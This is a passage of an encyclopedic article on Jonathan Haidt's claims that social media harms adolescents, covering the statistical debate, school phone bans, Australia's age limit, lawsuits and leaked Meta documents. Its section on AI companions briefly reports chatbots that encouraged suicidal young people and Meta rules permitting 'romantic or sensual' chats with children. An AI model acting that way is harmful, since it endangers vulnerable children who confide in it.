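The book spent 82 consecutive weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list, 12 of them at number one, according to Haidt's CV.

### Trends

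In *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter in the World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch (2026) ask whether social media is safe for the adolescents who use it now and, separately, whether its spread caused the rise in mental illness in the 2010s. They admit that the second question is harder to answer.

The decline in young people's mental health is fairly well established. According to CJR's summary of the book, rates of depression and anxiety among young Americans rose by more than 50% after 2010. Rausch and Haidt also found rising rates of self-harm, especially among girls, in the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Ontario. Between 2015 and 2018, the life satisfaction of 15-year-old girls fell significantly in 41 of 47 countries and territories, and that of boys fell in 33.

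*A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media* (Capraro, Globig and colleagues, 2025) reported the views of more than 120 researchers on 26 claims taken from Haidt's book. In the final round, 99% agreed there was evidence that American adolescents' mental health had declined over two decades. A few objected that teenagers' own reports are unreliable and that recent American data show some improvement.

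Trends can show when something changed, but many other things changed around 2012, as the psychologist Candice Odgers argued in a March 2024 review of *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature*. She accused Haidt of telling stories about trend lines and suggested other causes, including discrimination, the opioid epidemic and the lasting effects of the 2008 financial crisis on poor families.

Haidt replied eleven days later in *Yes, Social Media Really Is a Cause of the Epidemic*. He pointed out that American school shootings and opioids could not explain why girls in Australia began harming themselves more at about the same time. Twenge had also compared teenagers from families below the poverty line with those from families earning at least twice that much. Their depression rates were about the same until 2012, after which the better-off group's rate rose faster. This is strong evidence against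 the financial crisis as the main explanation, but much weaker evidence that phones were responsible, because smartphones reached all these countries at about the same time and there was no similar country without them for comparison.

### How a correlation can look both small and large

If social media causes depression, heavier users should on average be more depressed. Most studies find that they are, but researchers disagree about how much this matters.

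Haidt and Rausch rely on a British study by Kelly and colleagues (2019) of 10,904 14-year-olds. Girls who used social media for more than five hours a day were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as girls who used it for less than one. Haidt and Rausch also use a 2022 paper by Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues, who ran many versions of the same analysis on large surveys. The typical association between social media use and mental health was about −0.20 for girls but only −0.04 for boys, where a negative number means that heavier users had worse mental health.

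Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other. The −0.20 is a standardised regression coefficient, which is not quite a correlation, but squaring it gives a rough estimate of 0.04. Social media use would then account for about 4% of the differences in girls' mental health, which sounds trivial beside a risk 2.65 times as high.

Both can be true of the same girls. Consider a hypothetical school with 1,000 girls, a quarter of them heavy users, about the proportion in the British study. The other numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

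| | Depressed | Not depressed | Share depressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 heavy users | 100 | 150 | 40% |
| 750 other girls | 150 | 600 | 20% |

The correlation between heavy use and depression in this school is 0.20. Heavy use is a weak predictor of depression, since most heavy users are not depressed and most depressed girls are not heavy users, which is why one side calls the effect small. But heavy users are twice as likely as other girls to be depressed. If social media caused the whole difference, it would account for 50 of the school's 250 cases, which is not a trivial number. The British ratio is higher than two because it compares the heaviest users with the lightest, rather than with all other users. If 15% of the lightest users were depressed, a ratio of 2.65 would mean that about 40% of the heaviest users were.

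The 2.65 may not reflect cause and effect, because Haidt and Rausch calculated it from the raw percentages, without allowing for other differences between the girls. Unhappiness at home, for example, might lead a girl both to spend more time online and to become depressed.

### The argument about "blending"

Other researchers have reported much smaller correlations. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 226 studies, Jeff Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being. Haidt and Rausch object that this measure combines depression with outcomes such as social well-being. The meta-analysis also reported separate correlations of 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's influential 2019 study counted whether a child "shares readily with other children" as part of well-being.

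This is a good objection, because Haidt's claim is about anxiety and depression, especially in girls, and a measure of sharing toys does not test it. But researchers who keep narrowing the group and the outcome will eventually find a large correlation by chance. Twenge and Haidt reduced that risk by running many versions of their analysis, but they did not remove it, because they still chose which outcomes to include.

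Haidt and his colleagues made a similar complaint about three studies by Matti Vuorre and Przybylski that people often cite as evidence that social media is harmless. One compared the spread of Facebook with well-being in 72 countries. Another followed internet use, well-being and mental health around the world for nearly two decades, and the third compared the well-being of people with and without internet access.

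Léa Sigaud, Rausch, Alec McClean and Haidt answered in *Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used*, published in *Clinical Psychological Science*. They noted that Facebook had supplied the data for the first study and grouped everyone aged 13 to 34 together, so most of the "young" users were adults. They also said that one of the surveys had only about 40 people of each sex and age group per country each year, and that much of the global mental health data came from statistical modelling.

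Przybylski and Vuorre (2025), in *Where Science Meets Discourse*, had already replied to a draft. They said they had estimated results separately for each country, had disclosed most of these limits themselves, and had never set out to study teenage girls' use of social media. The reply shows that they hid nothing, but it also concedes the main point, which is that the three studies did not measure teenage girls' social media use. The studies therefore cannot show that it is safe for them.

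### Which comes first

A correlation also doesn't show whether social media makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers turn to social media. In her review, Odgers argued that studies that follow people over time point to the second explanation. The Week reported that an earlier review of about 40 studies, by Odgers and Michaeline Jensen, had found a small and inconsistent link between social media and depression or anxiety.

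Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support her. One did not measure time on social media, and another found that depression predicted later use only in girls. They prefer newer work, such as a 2025 study by Jason Nagata and colleagues, which found that increases in American children's social media use predicted later increases in depression. Other researchers using the same dataset found that earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later use.

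But the recent studies do not all agree. A 2025 meta-analysis of younger children found that screen use and emotional problems each predicted the other. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that social media use did not predict later symptoms in boys or girls. Their study came out as Haidt and Rausch were finishing their chapter, and Haidt and Rausch mention it only in an endnote, where they say they have asked for the data. Even when a study finds that use comes before symptoms, something else may have caused both. A falling-out with friends, for example, could lead first to more scrolling and then to depression.

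### Experiments

In an experiment, researchers choose at random who cuts down on social media, so the two groups should be alike at the start. Davis and Goldfield (2025) recruited 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 and told half to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. Their depression and anxiety fell compared with the other half's, and they slept better.

Burnell and colleagues (2025) combined 32 such trials, with 5,544 participants. Cutting down reduced depression by 0.19 of a standard deviation and anxiety by 0.28. The reduction in depression would move an average participant from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. These figures leave out trials with problems. Including them raises the reduction in depression slightly, to 0.22, but lowers the reduction in anxiety to 0.17.

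The psychologist Chris Ferguson combined 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088, with a margin of error from −0.018 to 0.197. He argued that this undermined the claim that cutting down on social media would improve teenagers' mental health. In a 2025 commentary, Rausch and Haidt objected that he had mixed very short trials with longer ones, and depression with general well-being, and had included several studies in which nobody reduced their use. When other researchers reanalysed his data, people who quit for less than a week felt worse (−0.175), while those who quit for longer felt better (0.156). Rausch and Haidt think the first group was going through withdrawal.

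Matthew Jané, who had criticised their reanalysis, was not persuaded and wrote that the two misunderstood meta-analysis (Jané, 2024, in *A Response to Jonathan Haidt's Response*), though he accepted some of their points. In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, he accused their analyst David Stein of questionable practices in splitting the studies into subgroups, and began his own meta-analysis. Jané was right to worry, because anyone who splits 27 studies in enough ways will find a group that shows an effect. But Burnell and colleagues found a benefit for depression in a separate analysis, so the result does not depend on how Haidt's team split Ferguson's data. Ferguson's own margin of error also just reaches 0.19, so his analysis failed to show a benefit but did not rule one out.

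Haidt and Rausch estimate that an effect of this size, applied to a whole population, would reduce depression by about a third after two weeks of cutting down. They use a common well-being scale on which the average score is about 51, the standard deviation is about 7, and a score below 41 suggests depression. About 7.7% of people would score below 41. The trials' average gain in well-being, 0.22 of a standard deviation, would raise everyone's score by about one and a half points and leave 5% below that line.

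The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that everyone gains equally, including people who are already severely depressed and people who hardly use social media. It also assumes the trial results are reliable, though participants know whether they have given up Instagram, and many probably expect to feel better. Most of the participants were students or other young adults, while Haidt's main concern is children going through puberty. He and Rausch may be right to think that several years of heavy use at that age could do far more harm than a few weeks can reveal, but these trials can't test that.

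The threshold for calling an effect "small" matters too. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* describes an argument by a group it calls HLI that even an effect of 0.09, almost the same as Ferguson's, could do substantial harm when millions of people use social media.

### When everyone goes online at once

Haidt argues, in reply to the small numbers, that most studies treat social media like sugar and measure only its effect on the person who consumes it. He thinks the greater damage came when whole groups of friends moved online. A girl who quits alone may then be lonelier than before, and a girl who never joined still has fewer friends to meet after school. Comparing users with non-users would miss this harm, because both are worse off.

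Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found some support for the idea that people feel trapped on social media. On average, American college students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram, but they were willing to pay to have most students on their campus, themselves included, quit together.

Natural experiments come closer to testing effects on whole groups. Economists have compared places that got fast internet earlier with places that got it later. In Spain, its arrival led to more hospital diagnoses of mental health problems among adolescent girls, but not boys. Researchers in Germany, Italy and the United States also found harm. In 2026, Churchill and Johnson linked American broadband to suicidal behaviour in teenagers, to bullying and body dissatisfaction in girls, and to lost sleep in boys. Another team studied Facebook, which opened to American colleges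 one after another between 2004 and 2006, and found that symptoms of mental illness increased soon after it arrived on a campus.

The Facebook study is probably Haidt's best causal evidence, because it examines the effect of social media itself on a whole community at once. But Facebook in 2004 was a website for college students, with no smartphone app and no endless supply of short videos. The broadband studies are more recent but less specific, because fast internet also brings games, pornography, online shopping and jobs. In one American study, broadband was followed by fewer suicides and better mental health, which the researchers attributed mainly to a stronger local economy.

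### How much proof is enough

Capraro and colleagues assembled a panel of experts to review the evidence. Before the review, two thirds of the experts said the effect of phones and social media depends on context, about a quarter called it negative overall and 4% called it positive. By the end, nearly all agreed that heavy use can cause some sleep problems and that the evidence on attention and addiction was mostly correlational. Over 93% considered the evidence for Haidt's three rules about phones, age limits and schools too preliminary to support or reject them.

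Haidt and Rausch helped to draft the claims and are among the paper's many co-authors, but they did not analyse the data. In their 2026 chapter, they describe the paper as finding strong agreement that 25 of the 26 claims were "probably true". The preprint reports a majority for 23, based on the experts' opinions before they reviewed the evidence together. A version titled *A collective review on some potential negative impacts* describes the evidence as insufficient for most claims outside a short list.

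Other reviews have also been cautious. In December 2023 the National Academies' *Highlights for Social Media and Adolescent Health* reported that published research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Expert bodies may disagree partly because they use different sources. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

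The argument became more bitter in October 2026, when newly released court papers showed that Meta had tried to stir up academics against Haidt. Odgers wrote that the company had never approached her about what to say and did not fund her research (*No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*). The researcher danah boyd wrote that many of Haidt's critics had known nothing about Meta's campaign (*No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*). The campaign does not make Ferguson's average or Cheng's results any less accurate.

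Haidt and Rausch present their chapter as the case for the prosecution and ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, which is whether social media is probably harmful. They think this standard is enough because making children wait until 16 for an account unnecessarily would do much less harm than letting millions of them suffer for years. By that standard, the evidence that heavy use harms some adolescents is good enough to take seriously, but the evidence that social media caused most of the rise since 2012 is much weaker.

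In Odgers's view, this comparison leaves out the risk that governments will neglect the other things that make teenagers unhappy. One finding in the 2026 World Happiness Report supports her case. Among girls in Britain and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between those with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school was four times the gap between light and heavy users of social media. But this is also a correlation, and happier girls may find it easier to feel that they belong.

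## The campaign: school rules, age limits and warnings about AI companions, 2024 to 2026

After *The Anxious Generation* came out in March 2024, Haidt built a campaign to persuade parents and governments to act without waiting for researchers to agree.

The campaign's main organisation is the TAG Movement, named after the initials of *The Anxious Generation*. The *Biography* on Jonathan Haidt's website describes it as a "fiscally sponsored" nonprofit, which means an established charity lends it legal status and handles its money. Haidt's CV dates the movement to 2025. Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, reports that his business school helps fund the campaign. TAG aims to end the "tech-based childhood", a broader target than the book's phone-based childhood because it includes AI.

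Let Grow, which Haidt co-founded several years earlier, promotes the other half of his argument, that children need more freedom offline. It encourages schools to assign homework in which children do something new on their own, such as running an errand. It also supports state laws that stop officials from treating ordinary independence as neglect.

In 2025 Haidt published *The Amazing Generation*, a book for children written with Catherine Price, a science journalist known for a book on cutting back on phone use. Its subtitle describes it as a guide to "fun and freedom in a screen-filled world".

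Haidt's requests follow the norms in his earlier book. He asks parents to agree on them with the parents of their children's friends, because a family that acts alone may leave its teenager isolated. He wants schools to keep phones away at lunch too, so that children might talk to one another. He also wants legislators to make companies enforce a minimum age of 16 for social media. American privacy law in effect sets the age at 13, and a child can usually get round it by entering a false birth date.

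### What happened when schools banned phones

France restricted phones in schools in 2018 and Florida passed its first such law in 2023, before Haidt's book was published, but restrictions spread much faster afterwards. By the end of 2025, more than 30 American states had restricted phones in schools, and Brazil had passed a national law. Some politicians credited Haidt. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, sent copies of his book to other governors and her state's legislators.

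Because schools banned phones at different times, economists can treat the bans as natural experiments. They compare the change in results at schools that had just banned phones with the change at schools that had not.

In *Ill Communication* (2016), Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy studied phone bans at 91 schools in four English cities. After a ban, exam scores at age 16 rose by about 6% of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to between the 52nd and 53rd. The pupils with the weakest earlier results gained more than twice as much, and the strongest gained nothing. Dany Kessel and colleagues repeated the study in Sweden in 2020 and found no effect on marks, with estimates precise enough to rule out even small gains. Most of the English bans came before teenagers widely owned smartphones, so the English study is better evidence about distraction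 in general than about Instagram.

David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) studied a large urban school district in Florida. A phone ban took effect in every school there at once, so they compared schools where students had used their phones heavily before the ban with schools where they had used them less. Suspensions rose in the first year, especially among black students, and then began to fall. Test scores improved by roughly one percentile in the second year, and students had fewer unexcused absences.

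Unlike the evidence above, Sara Abrahamsson's 2024 study of Norwegian middle schools tests Haidt's main concern, which is mental health. Girls at schools that banned phones had about 60% fewer specialist consultations for psychological symptoms, and their marks improved. Bullying fell among girls and boys. These results strongly support Haidt's case, but a 60% fall is surprisingly large for a rule that applies only during school hours, and the study needs repeating elsewhere.

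In 2025, a British team led by Victoria Goodyear compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 schools, 20 of which restricted phones and 10 of which allowed them. Pupils at the stricter schools used their phones less during the school day, but not significantly less over the whole week, and their mental well-being was no better. The study is weaker than a natural experiment because it compared different schools at one time instead of following the same schools through a change of policy. But it suggests that a school ban might fail to improve mental health because pupils still spend about the same total time on their phones.

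### Australia's minimum age

An age limit also covers evenings and weekends, so it should test Haidt's theory better than a school rule does. Australia adopted the first national minimum age of 16 for social media, and Haidt's influence there is unusually easy to trace. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, has said his wife read *The Anxious Generation* and told him to do something about it. His state drew up a proposal, and the federal parliament passed the national law in November 2024.

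The law took effect on 10 December 2025 and initially covered ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million if they fail to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. By April 2026 France and Malaysia had passed their own bans, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In conversation with Jonathan Haidt* (2026).

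The Australian government soon announced that platforms had removed access to 4.7 million accounts. In January 2026 a writer on the academic blog Crooked Timber, in *The social media ban that wasn't* (2026), called this figure "almost certainly bogus", since it would mean two to four accounts for every child affected, though duplicate and abandoned accounts might explain part of the total. He thought most children were still using social media and that the minority who had lost access felt left out, but his evidence was thin, because only one parent had told him of children being thrown off. The number of closed accounts also does not measure whether anyone is sleeping better or feeling less depressed.

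If he was right about enforcement, Haidt's own theory predicts a poor result, because a ban that removes a few children from Instagram but leaves their friends on it could make those few lonelier. A poor result could therefore mean that social media was never the main problem, or only that too few children stopped using it. Researchers will need to measure how much teenagers' use fell before they can tell which explanation is right.

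### The courts and the objections

American states have also gone to court. In late March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices aimed at children. Days later a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had addicted a young girl to their platforms.

In August Meta agreed to pay $17.1 billion to settle claims by 47 states and the District of Columbia, to limit how long teenagers can spend on its platforms, and to drop some features. In *Haidt's Moment*, an article for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Wolfe (2026) wrote that the case was built explicitly on the arguments in Haidt's book, and quoted a *New York Times* report that Haidt had briefed some of the attorneys general over Zoom. The case is good evidence of his influence but adds little to the science, since the states sued under privacy and consumer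 protection laws and the settlement meant the court did not have to decide whether Instagram causes depression.

Wolfe's colleague Elizabeth Nolan Brown objected to such lawsuits on free speech grounds. The states said they were challenging design features such as "like" counts, notifications and recommendation algorithms, not users' posts. Brown answered that nobody could become addicted to these features without the posts, so the states were really punishing speech. Her argument has some force on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see, but less on notifications that arrive during the night. Wolfe agrees with much of what Haidt wants for teenagers but would leave it to parents and schools, though she concedes that this is hard when other families do nothing.

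Age limits also raise a privacy problem, because a platform cannot identify its 15-year-olds without checking its adults too, by examining documents, scanning faces or guessing ages from behaviour. Australia's law forbids platforms from making government identification the only way to prove age, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Some teenagers also use their phones to get help. boyd, who has worked with Crisis Text Line, a text-message counselling service, wrote that some of those who contact it in their darkest moments would lose "an essential lifeline" without a phone. This is a stronger argument against taking phones away altogether than against Haidt's proposals, since he would let younger children carry basic phones, which can send texts. But a teenager with unsupportive parents may also depend on friends met through social media, and an age limit would cut off contact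 with them.

Mizuko Ito, a researcher whose argument is close to boyd's, thinks the campaign for bans has crowded out better remedies, such as privacy laws and more control over recommendation algorithms. According to Techdirt, a technology blog that strongly supports her, Odgers went further in a 2026 TED talk, warning that bans would do far more damage to teenagers' mental health. The blog also reported her argument that teenagers are doing well in many respects, with violence, drinking and pregnancy at historic lows. Those gains are real, but they are compatible with a rise in depression, because a teenager who stays at home with a phone has fewer chances to drink or get into a fight.

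### What Meta's staff discussed

In October 2026 the federal litigation against Meta produced documents about Haidt. O'Connor (2026), in *It’s now official, tech is the new tobacco*, wrote that Meta had included lawyers in sensitive correspondence to keep it confidential, and that a judge had rejected its claim to confidentiality. The documents include notes of a discussion in 2023, before *The Anxious Generation* came out. The Spanish news site Qué!, in *Meta planeó una 'estrategia de susurro' contra Jonathan Haidt* (2026), reported that Meta staff discussed a "whisper strategy" for setting academics against him.

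According to the notes, Curtiss Cobb, then a Meta vice president for research, appears to have asked, "How do we get the academic community to disavow Haidt?" He seems to have thought the company could not co-opt the academics, so he wondered how to enrage them. Cobb, who has a doctorate in sociology and belonged to one of the company's research teams, was not a publicist, as Auerbach (2026) points out in *Meta’s Jonathan Haidt ‘smear campaign’ is Big Tech overreach*.

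Someone at the meeting also hoped to get "Gellman" to write a takedown, presumably meaning Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who often criticises weak research in public. Gelman replied that nobody at Facebook or Meta had ever contacted him about Haidt, and called the plan "absolutely horrible". Odgers and boyd also denied any involvement. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, read the unsealed notes and found no direct reference to Odgers. A London *Times* article had cast suspicion on her by discussing her criticism alongside the notes.

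The Australian outlet Crikey reported that Haidt had also accused researchers of bad faith, privately telling a politician that they were hiding social media's harms to teenagers (linked in a notice from the UCI School of Social Sciences, *Anxious Generation’s Jonathan Haidt privately told politician*, 2024). Odgers told Crikey that his message "runs counter to the scientific consensus".

On its website, Meta attributes teenagers' mental health problems to several factors, including academic pressure, school safety and in-person bullying. This is its general position and does not address the notes.

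The notes show what some of Meta's staff wanted, but not whether Haidt is right. A company might attack a critic because it knows he is right, or because he is persuasive and could cost it money.

Other documents in the release matter more for the science. O'Connor, a philosopher of science, describes Meta researchers complaining that the company's lawyers were stopping them from studying young people's mental health. The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve a study that covered only positive outcomes. Law360, in *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, also reported that the company had rejected internal efforts to study the question. If so, one reason the evidence remains thin may be that the company with the best data chose not to study it.

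O'Connor also lists Meta's plans to influence the National Academies, whose cautious 2023 report Odgers cites in support of her view. Meta's staff hoped to "get credit" for proposing the review and to "greatly shape" its questions. These plans give readers a reason to ask who chose the questions, but they do not prove that Meta succeeded or that the committee misread the studies. O'Connor and her collaborators have separately found that at least half of the prominent social media studies they examined had ties to technology companies that should have been disclosed, and that many of the researchers had not disclosed them.

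### AI companions

Haidt has begun to make a similar case about AI. In *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, published on After Babel in late 2025, he told parents not to give children AI companions or AI toys for the holidays. An AI companion is a chatbot designed to be a friend, partner or confidant, and some companies have begun putting chatbots into dolls and stuffed animals. He cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one several times a month.

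Haidt extrapolates much of his argument about AI chatbots from social media. Some of the same companies sell chatbots, and they still profit by holding people's attention. Researchers took years to study social media, and by then most teenagers were using it. Haidt therefore wants to treat any technology that radically changes childhood as harmful until someone shows that it is safe. He compares chatbots to friendly aliens who have just landed, and asks whether parents would send their children to play with them.

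The comparison with social media fits some harms better than others. A chatbot could take time away from sleep or friends, as Instagram can. But a private conversation with a chatbot has no audience of classmates, so it does not expose a child to the bullying and exclusion that Haidt blames on social media in the same way. A chatbot also carries dangers that Instagram does not, because it can itself give a child bad advice. Haidt points to cases in which chatbots encouraged suicidal young people, and to internal Meta rules that permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. These are good reasons to demand safeguards, but they do not show how often children come to harm.

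The research is much thinner than Haidt's confidence suggests, as After Babel acknowledges in a note to the same post. The main study it cites, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), found that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, particularly if they had few friends offline, used the chatbot intensively or told it a great deal about themselves. As in the early studies of social media, the direction of cause is unclear, because lonely people may seek out chatbots. Other studies analyse teenagers' Reddit posts about something resembling addiction, but these posts cannot show how common the problem is.

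Haidt and his colleagues also mention short-term benefits, including less loneliness, but their claim that researchers have not compared chatbots with human contact is too sweeping. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues made this comparison in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). They found that a session with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. They also found that loneliness fell over a week of use. However, their participants were adults, and a week is far too short to show whether a child who confides in a chatbot will make fewer friends. No study that After Babel cites shows lasting effects in either direction, so Haidt's prediction that chatbots will replace children's friendships remains unconfirmed.

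This uncertainty may not matter much for an AI stuffed animal, since a child loses little by getting an ordinary one. The decision is harder for an isolated 16-year-old who already talks to a chatbot every night.

Haidt argued in an April 2026 TED talk that screens and AI are cutting people off from the close social ties they need, and he recommended an attitude he calls "technoskepticism", according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. At a symposium he said that people are "getting dumber" just as machines get smarter. Fortune (2026) linked this to American school test results, which stopped improving around 2012, and reported that some of his students could no longer get through a page without turning to TikTok. Many other things also changed after 2012, which weakens the test results as evidence, as it does the mental health trends.

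### The commencement address

New York University chose Haidt to address its graduating class at Yankee Stadium in May 2026. Earlier that year it had launched NYU IRL, a programme of device-free spaces and events that his work inspired.

The four-member executive committee of the student government asked the university to reconsider its choice of Haidt as speaker. Washington Square News reported that the committee objected mainly to his "disturbing rhetoric" on antiracism, social justice and diversity programmes. The committee also said that some students found NYU IRL "reductive" and thought it overlooked more pressing problems than digital distraction, and it suspected that the university had chosen him to avoid risk. The choice of speaker was already sensitive because New York University had banned live student speeches at its individual schools' ceremonies after a speaker made pro-Palestinian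 remarks the year before.

Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group, called Haidt a "pop psychologist" who spreads unscientific claims about children and the internet. But Hannah Swartz, a graduating psychology student whom he had helped start a club, told *The New York Times* that he was not blaming her generation. The College Fix, a conservative-leaning student news site, quoted her as saying that he was "trying to empower us".

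On 14 May graduates booed as the university's president welcomed Haidt to the stage, and about three dozen walked out during his speech. He joked that they must all be thinking, "Thank God they finally found a social psychologist." He told them to do hard things with other people and to take control of their attention, which he said some of the biggest corporations in history were trying to take from them. He described a course in which he has students turn off notifications and delete social media apps.

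He said little about diversity programmes or campus politics, the subjects that had prompted most of the protest. In After Babel's *Treasure Your Attention* (2026), he wrote that he was used to arguing from evidence for academic audiences, but had set out this time to give advice. The protesters did not try to stop him, unlike those who stopped Charles Murray at Middlebury College in 2017. He finished the address and received an honorary doctorate.
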